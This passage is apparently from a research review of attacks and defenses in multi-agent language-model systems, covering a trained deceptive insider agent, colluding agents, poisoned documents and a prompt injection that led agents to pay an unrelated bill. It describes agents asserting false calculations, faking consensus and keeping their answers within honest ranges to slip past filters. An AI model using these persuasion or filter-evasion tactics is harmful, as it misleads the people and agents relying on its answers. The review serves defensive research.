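These tests involved one model at a time, and a group with several honest members might be harder to fool. But distributed machine learning, which does rely on groups, has a similar history. Many computers each send proposed changes to a shared model's parameters, and a server averages them. One hostile computer can ruin an average, so researchers switched to medians and trimmed averages, which work much like the filters on extreme values. Attackers then learned to keep their values within the range of the honest ones.

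Suppose seven honest machines suggest 0.7, 0.8 and so on up to 1.3, and two hostile machines both suggest 0.7. Discarding the two highest and two lowest values leaves an average of 0.9, while the honest machines' average is 1.0. The hostile machines would have got the same result by suggesting −100, but they would have been easy to spot. Because 0.7 is within the honest range, they look honest and can pull the average in the same direction at every training step. Nasr and colleagues list defenses against this kind of poisoning among those that later attacks have regularly broken.

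### One trained insider among four agents

Ju and colleagues tested whether one language model could persuade a group of others to choose a wrong answer. Four agents discussed exam questions with up to ten options. Three were honest and ran on Qwen3.5-9B. The fourth, the insider, ran on the smaller Qwen3-4B and had to promote a randomly chosen wrong option. After three rounds of short arguments, the three honest agents submitted final answers, and their majority vote decided the result.

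The insider knew the honest agents' instructions and had records of earlier debates, but had no access to the models' internals. Ju and colleagues trained it by trial and error against a simulation of the honest agents, rewarding it when the majority chose its wrong option. They then tested it against the real agents on 400 new questions, running each question three times.

| Attacker | Honest agents' accuracy |
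|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Untrained insider with hostile instructions | 61.0% |
| Four earlier persuasion attacks | 53.5% to 60.1% |
| Strongest earlier attack (P-RL) | 42.8% |
| Trained insider | 25.4% |

The honest agents lost 8 points under hostile instructions alone and 43 under the full attack. Testing with only a prompted attacker would have made this group seem fairly robust.

The group of four agents, one of them a traitor, exactly satisfied n ≥ 3f+1. The traitor's vote wasn't counted, so all of the damage came from honest agents giving wrong answers that they wouldn't otherwise have given.

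In one debate, the question was what Python returns for the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4. An honest agent first answered 10. The insider wrote out the addition, gave the total as 12, and declared that the group had reached a consensus. The honest agent said it agreed with this calculation and changed its answer to 12.

That example suggests the honest agents were unusually easy to persuade, and the setup supports this. One of the three had instructions describing it as "EXTREMELY SUGGESTIBLE". That can't explain the whole result, because the three together averaged 25.4%, so the other two averaged at most 38% even if that agent was always wrong. The reply format may matter more. The agents could give only one to three sentences of argument and an answer, so they couldn't work through a problem before responding. Models that reason at length first might well catch a false sum.

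The attack was also hard to detect. Ju and colleagues gave the finished transcripts to another copy of the honest agents' model and asked it to name the hostile agent, if there was one. It identified the trained insider in 13.0% of debates and the P-RL attacker in 58.7%. In debates with no attacker, it accused an agent 20.5% of the time. It therefore blamed an innocent agent more often than it caught the trained insider, and removing agents on this evidence would usually harm the group.

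The insider also lowered accuracy by 38 to 53 points on four question sets it hadn't trained on, which covered common misconceptions, graduate-level science, logic and medicine. When Ju and colleagues reworded the honest agents' instructions, the attack kept 89% to 94% of its effect.

### What the filters recovered

Ju and colleagues then gave the honest agents three of the defenses covered earlier, plus a new one that trains the agents to resist. They adapted each filter to decide which messages an agent gets to read:

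- W-MSR, which normally drops extreme numbers, made each agent ignore the dissenting neighbor whose answer had the least support.
- SAC made each agent ignore up to one reply that a judge model scored below the agent's own.
- CP-WBFT hid every neighbor that was less confident than the agent reading.

| Defense | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
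| None | 68.9% | 25.4% | |
| W-MSR | 68.4% | 46.1% | 48% |
| SAC | 68.3% | 36.8% | 26% |
| CP-WBFT | 67.9% | 32.3% | 16% |
| Training the honest agents | 71.3% | 68.8% | nearly all |

None of the filters reduced performance much when there was no attack, but under attack the best of them recovered only about half of the lost performance. Because these filters are adaptations, the results are better evidence about the ideas behind them than about the original protocols.

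W-MSR probably didn't do better because honest agents often disagree at the start. When Ju and colleagues drew a second opening answer from the same agent for the same question, it matched the first only 58% of the time. If the three honest agents agree, the insider is the only dissenter and they all ignore it, but in a split group the neighbor with the least support may be an honest one.

An insider that knew about this filter could exploit it. Suppose two honest agents hold the right answer, P, and a third holds a wrong answer, Q. If the insider argues for another wrong answer, R, the third agent hears P, P and R. The filter removes R, which leaves the agent with two good reasons to reconsider. If the insider backs Q instead, the agent hears P, P and Q, and the filter removes one of the honest neighbors because they are the only ones that disagree with the agent. The insider avoids removal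 by keeping its answer among those honest agents already hold, much as an attacker in numerical consensus can keep its value within the honest range.

Under CP-WBFT, an agent hides messages from neighbors that are less confident than it is. This should have made the insider's messages easy to hide, since the program measured how likely the insider's model was to give its assigned answer, and Ju and colleagues expected that likelihood to be low. One weakness of the rule is that an agent unsure of its answer hides the fewest messages and is also the most open to persuasion.

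SAC depends on a judge that can tell a good argument from a bad one. The insider learned to write what looks like a derivation of the wrong answer. This is a much harder test for the judge than the replies to unrelated questions that Lee and colleagues used.

In the number game, three honest agents try to settle on the same position between 0 and 20. The results show even more clearly how a weak attacker can make a defense look stronger than it is. Each figure is the share of 1,000 games in which the honest agents agreed within ten rounds.

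| Defense | No attack | Attacker with hostile instructions | Trained insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 32.4% | 14.0% |
| W-MSR | not tested | 46.9% | 23.3% |
| CP-WBFT | 71.5% | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| SAC | 25.1% | 29.4% | 13.7% |

W-MSR brings agreement back to the level of an undefended group with no attacker when the attacker is prompted, but it recovers less than a third of the lost agreement when the attacker is a trained insider. CP-WBFT helps against the prompted attacker but not against the trained insider.

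Even with no attacker, SAC lowered agreement from 45.8% to 25.1%, a liveness failure caused by the defense itself. The harm didn't show up in the debates, where SAC left accuracy almost unchanged, so a defense needs to be tested without attacks on every kind of task it will be used for.

Undefended groups often failed to agree even when they had more time. With four to eight honest agents and up to 50 rounds, 62% to 66% of attacked games still ended without agreement, compared with 36% to 48% of games with no attacker. The insider's place in the network mattered more than extra time. In a star-shaped network, agreement fell from 24.1% to 1.8% with the insider at the center, but rose from 80.4% to 88.1% with the insider at the edge and a stubborn honest agent at the center.

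Ju and colleagues also tried the trained insider on six other models in the number game without retraining it, and it was the strongest attacker on four of them. On Gemma-3-12B, it lowered agreement from 94.1% to 75.3%, but a version trained only to imitate hostile messages did just as well (75.1%). The debates used only Qwen3.5-9B for the honest agents, so nobody knows yet how far the 25.4% carries over to other models or to groups of mixed models.

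### Teaching honest agents to hold their ground

The defense that worked was adversarial training of the honest agents. Ju and colleagues ran the insider against these agents and collected the messages they saw under attack. For each message, they had the honest model write several replies and compared them with the answer the same agent had given in the same round without an attacker. They then trained the model on about 5,700 pairs of replies to prefer the one that matched that answer over the one that did not.

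Training the agents on attack examples raised their accuracy under attack from 25.4% to 68.8%. The examples came from an earlier version of the insider, so the agents also resisted a stronger attacker than the one they had trained against. Accuracy against P-RL, which they had never encountered, rose from 42.8% to 68.1%. The agents resisted these attacks even though one of them still had instructions to follow the others.

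The training never used the correct answers. It rewarded agents for sticking with what they would have said anyway, so an agent that has learned to ignore a persuasive liar might also ignore a lone colleague who is right. Accuracy without an attack rose slightly, from 68.9% to 71.3%, which is reassuring, but that average doesn't separate out the debates in which an agent needed correcting. One could check this by counting how often agents that start out wrong still switch to a right answer that only one other agent holds.

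The more serious worry is that Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the insider against any of the defenses, including this one, which they list as a limitation. The 68.8% therefore describes an attacker that had practiced on the old agents. Three of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke also trained a model on examples of attacks to teach it to resist new ones. A persuader that practiced against the hardened agents might do much better, or it might find little left to exploit.

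Adversarial training also requires control over the honest models. An operator that runs its own open models has that control, but a group that combines models from several companies usually doesn't, so it depends on each company to train its model to resist bad arguments.

Counting only the answers agents give before the discussion would also keep the insider from changing their votes. Ju and colleagues didn't include this among their defenses, but it is a useful baseline because a group that does worse after debating than before shouldn't debate.

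### When the attackers have the votes

A group can also lose when its honest members keep their answers. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents that debated for one round, after which a sixth model, the orchestrator, read their answers and evidence and made the final decision. Most tests used GPT-4o, now an old model. The hostile agents followed fixed instructions. They all pushed the same wrong answer, each pushed its own wrong answer, or each told different agents different things.

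The table shows how often the group got a factual question wrong that it had answered correctly with no attack.

| Hostile agents (of five) | Same wrong answer | Each its own wrong answer | Different stories to different agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 7.5% | not reported |
| 2 | 17.0% | 11.3% | not reported |
| 3 | 28.3% | 11.3% | 5.7% |

These percentages rest on few questions. The group initially answered only about half of the 100 questions correctly, and 28.3% corresponds to 15 of 53 right answers turning wrong. That is compatible with a true rate between about 18% and 42%. Some answers also change by chance from one run to the next. When the hostile agents had goals other than changing the answer, such as making the group read a forbidden file, 1.9% to 3.8% of right answers still turned wrong. Further rounds of debate made no clear difference (26.9% with two rounds and 33.3%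 with three).

With three colluding agents, only 3.26% of the honest agents that started with a right answer gave it up during the debate, which matches three agents out of 92. So when the group lost a right answer, it was usually because the honest agents were outnumbered.

The honest agents weren't strictly outvoted, because the orchestrator didn't count votes. Three colluders out of five would win every strict majority vote, but the orchestrator kept the right answer on 72% of these questions. In one case where it failed, the question was which film ranks first at the worldwide box office. Both honest agents said *Avatar*, and the three hostile ones said *Avengers: Endgame*. After the debate, the honest agents backed neither answer and called the evidence unclear. The orchestrator chose *Endgame*, citing the agreement among the other three. Liu and colleagues don't say whether becoming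 unsure counts as giving up a right answer, so their result may slightly understate how often the hostile agents persuaded the honest ones.

Relying on an orchestrator also creates a single point of failure. When Liu and colleagues made the orchestrator hostile, the group gave a wrong answer every time.

The third column of the table shows that telling different members different things was the least effective way to spoil an answer. This is surprising because the same behavior makes the classical Byzantine generals problem so hard. Here, the three liars split their own support by telling inconsistent stories while the honest agents agreed with each other, so an attacker that only wants a wrong answer does better by repeating one lie.

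Newer models resisted the colluders much better. With GPT-5 in every role, 6.9% of previously correct answers became wrong. With GPT-6 Astra, 3.3% did, which is about the level of chance. But the attackers followed the same kind of fixed instructions as before, and nobody trained them against the stronger models.

Misleading documents did more damage than hostile agents. Liu and colleagues planted false documents in the databases that three of the five agents searched. Although the agents stayed honest, 60.4% of previously correct answers became wrong. The figure was roughly 82% for a single agent with a poisoned database, so the group helped. The documents may have done more damage than the colluding agents partly because a misled honest agent passes on the false evidence in good faith, along with what looks like a source.

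Debate was also less protective when the agents could act. In a banking task, the user had asked only for an address update, but a shared file contained a hostile instruction to read an unrelated bill that requested payment. Two of the five honest agents at first recommended paying it. After one round of debate all five did, and the orchestrator sent $98.70. A single agent that read the same bill only updated the address.

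### Persuasion and outvoting need different defenses

The two studies measured opposite failures:

| | Ju and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile agents | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Source of the hostile messages | Training against a simulation of the group | Fixed instructions |
| Do hostile answers count in the decision? | No | Yes |
| Right group answers lost | at least 63% | 28.3% |
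| Honest agents' right answers lost | at least 63% | 3.3% |

The baselines differ slightly. Ju and colleagues compared the honest agents with the same agents in debates without an attacker, while Liu and colleagues compared each agent with its own first answer.

The 3.3% in the last row probably has more to do with weak attacks than with GPT-4o's defenses, although GPT-4o may be harder to persuade than Qwen3.5-9B and had documents to check claims against. The attackers in that row had instructions but no training. With the same three honest agents, the untrained insider with hostile instructions destroyed only about 11% of their right answers, and training raised that to at least 63%. The 3.3% is therefore weak evidence of how the GPT-4o group would fare against a skilled persuader.

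Most of the defenses borrowed from distributed systems protect against outvoting. Quorums, caps on clone groups and limits on false identities restrict how much of the final decision an attacker controls. They would have helped in the second study, where attackers made up most of the group, but done nothing in the first. Message filters, trust marks that agents read during the debate, and adversarial training protect against persuasion, but would do little for two honest agents facing three colluders. A system that admits unknown agents and lets them send messages to the others needs both kinds of defense.

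### What each defense has faced so far

For each defense, the table lists the strongest attacker in any published test and the information that attacker had.

| Defense | Strongest attacker tested | What the attacker had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Signed quorum over agents' verdicts | Agents that read the honest messages before writing their own | The current round of messages |
| W-MSR, CP-WBFT and SAC | The trained insider | The honest agents' instructions and past debates, but not the filter |
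| Adversarial training of honest agents | The trained insider | Practice against the agents as they were before the training |
| Voting weights from agreement (Optimal Weight) | None | |
| Median of many judges (DecentLLMs) | Seven of 15 judges giving full marks to one hostile answer | Which answer to favor |
| Credibility scores with a coordinator | Four hostile agents out of five | The other agents' messages |
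| Trust weights written into the prompt | One agent defending an assigned wrong answer | Not its own weight |
| DynaTrust | Sleeper agents that mix attacks with normal work | Nothing about the defense; the requests followed a standard collection |
| DART | Agents that turn hostile and corrupt some of their work | Not the removal threshold |
| MiniRep | Hostile agents that take turns attacking | The current state of the defense |
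| Separate trust scores for each skill | An agent that collects easy successes in a related skill | The scoring formula |
| G-Safeguard | Kinds of attack missing from its training data | Nothing about the detector |
| XG-Guard and SAIGuard | Hostile prompts, tools and memories | Nothing about the detector; several papers share these attacks |
| A-Trust | Four existing attacks, with up to three of four agents hostile | Nothing about the filter |
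| Diverse panel of validators | Unsafe proposals built from templates | Nothing about the panel |
| AgentValve | 10,000 false identities | The limit has a proof that covers any behavior |

Only two rows describe an attacker that used knowledge of the defense. In one of them, Xia and Wang attacked their own method. They needed no large experiment to find a way around its formula for borrowing trust between skills, and then a way around their repair.

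The other is MiniRep, whose attacker knew the state of the defense but couldn't send messages to the honest agents.

No published test in this list combines an attacker that has learned to persuade with knowledge of the defense it faces. The trained insider had learned to persuade but had no knowledge of the defense. He et al. didn't test attackers that know about A-Trust, but they showed that the filter kept working against existing attacks when the agents ran on GPT-4o and the filter ran on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. That result covers stronger speakers, but not speakers that are trying to get past the filter.

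### What a proper test would require

Security research usually assumes that the attacker knows how the system works and lacks only its secret keys. Nasr and colleagues test language-model defenses under the same assumption, with the attacker given one of three levels of access: the model's internals, the probabilities it assigns to its outputs, or only its text. Tests of agent groups should also state the attacker's level of access. An outsider who joins an open group may see only messages. The owner of one of the agents also sees everything that reaches that agent, and can practice attacks privately if the other members run on public models.

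Testing the defenses against an adaptive adversary requires training the attacker against the defended group. For the filters in the debates, this means retraining the insider with each filter switched on. Ju and colleagues have published their code, and their insider already learns in a simulation, so this experiment is feasible. For adversarial training, researchers would train a new insider against the hardened agents, harden the agents again, and repeat until neither side gains much. The defenses should be judged by the accuracy that remains after the attacker's last round of training.

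Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on the attacker's computing power, because they argue that a defense isn't secure in any strong sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. A tester who stops early learns only that the defense takes a lot of computing power to break, which is worth reporting along with the amount used. They also recommend trying several kinds of attack, including attacks by people, because one method can fail for reasons unrelated to the defense, and they consider the defense robust only if every attack fails.

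Testing a defense for a group of agents has requirements that testing a single model doesn't. If a protocol is supposed to tolerate two hostile agents out of seven, the test needs seven agents, including two hostile ones that coordinate. Ju and colleagues used one insider in a group of four and left cooperation between insiders for later work. The attackers should also be free to exploit every channel that the defense opens, which may include the messages it reads, the scores it assigns and the results it remembers. For example, they could inflate the scores they give each other, build a good record before attacking, or try to get an honest agent removed.

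Testing defenses against slow attacks requires long experiments. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, classified 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. Some trust experiments run for a hundred tasks or more, but they fix the moment of betrayal in advance. An adaptive attacker would wait for a task where its vote or message will decide the outcome.

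The choice of honest agents matters as much to a test as the choice of attackers. The honest agents should be models that people would deploy, with room to reason and their usual tools. Otherwise the test may exaggerate the danger, as the debates possibly did by keeping replies short. Some groups should mix models from different companies, since an insider that has practiced against one model may fail against another.

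Finally, an evaluation should report enough detail to tell the causes of failure apart. Each defense needs a run with no attack, which is how SAC was found to do harm in the number game. Repeated runs with no attack show how many answers change by chance. The evaluation should report the honest agents' accuracy before and after the debate, along with the group's final answer, so that readers can tell whether the honest agents changed their minds or lost the vote. It also needs many questions. The 3.3% for GPT-6 Astra is two failures out of 61, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.
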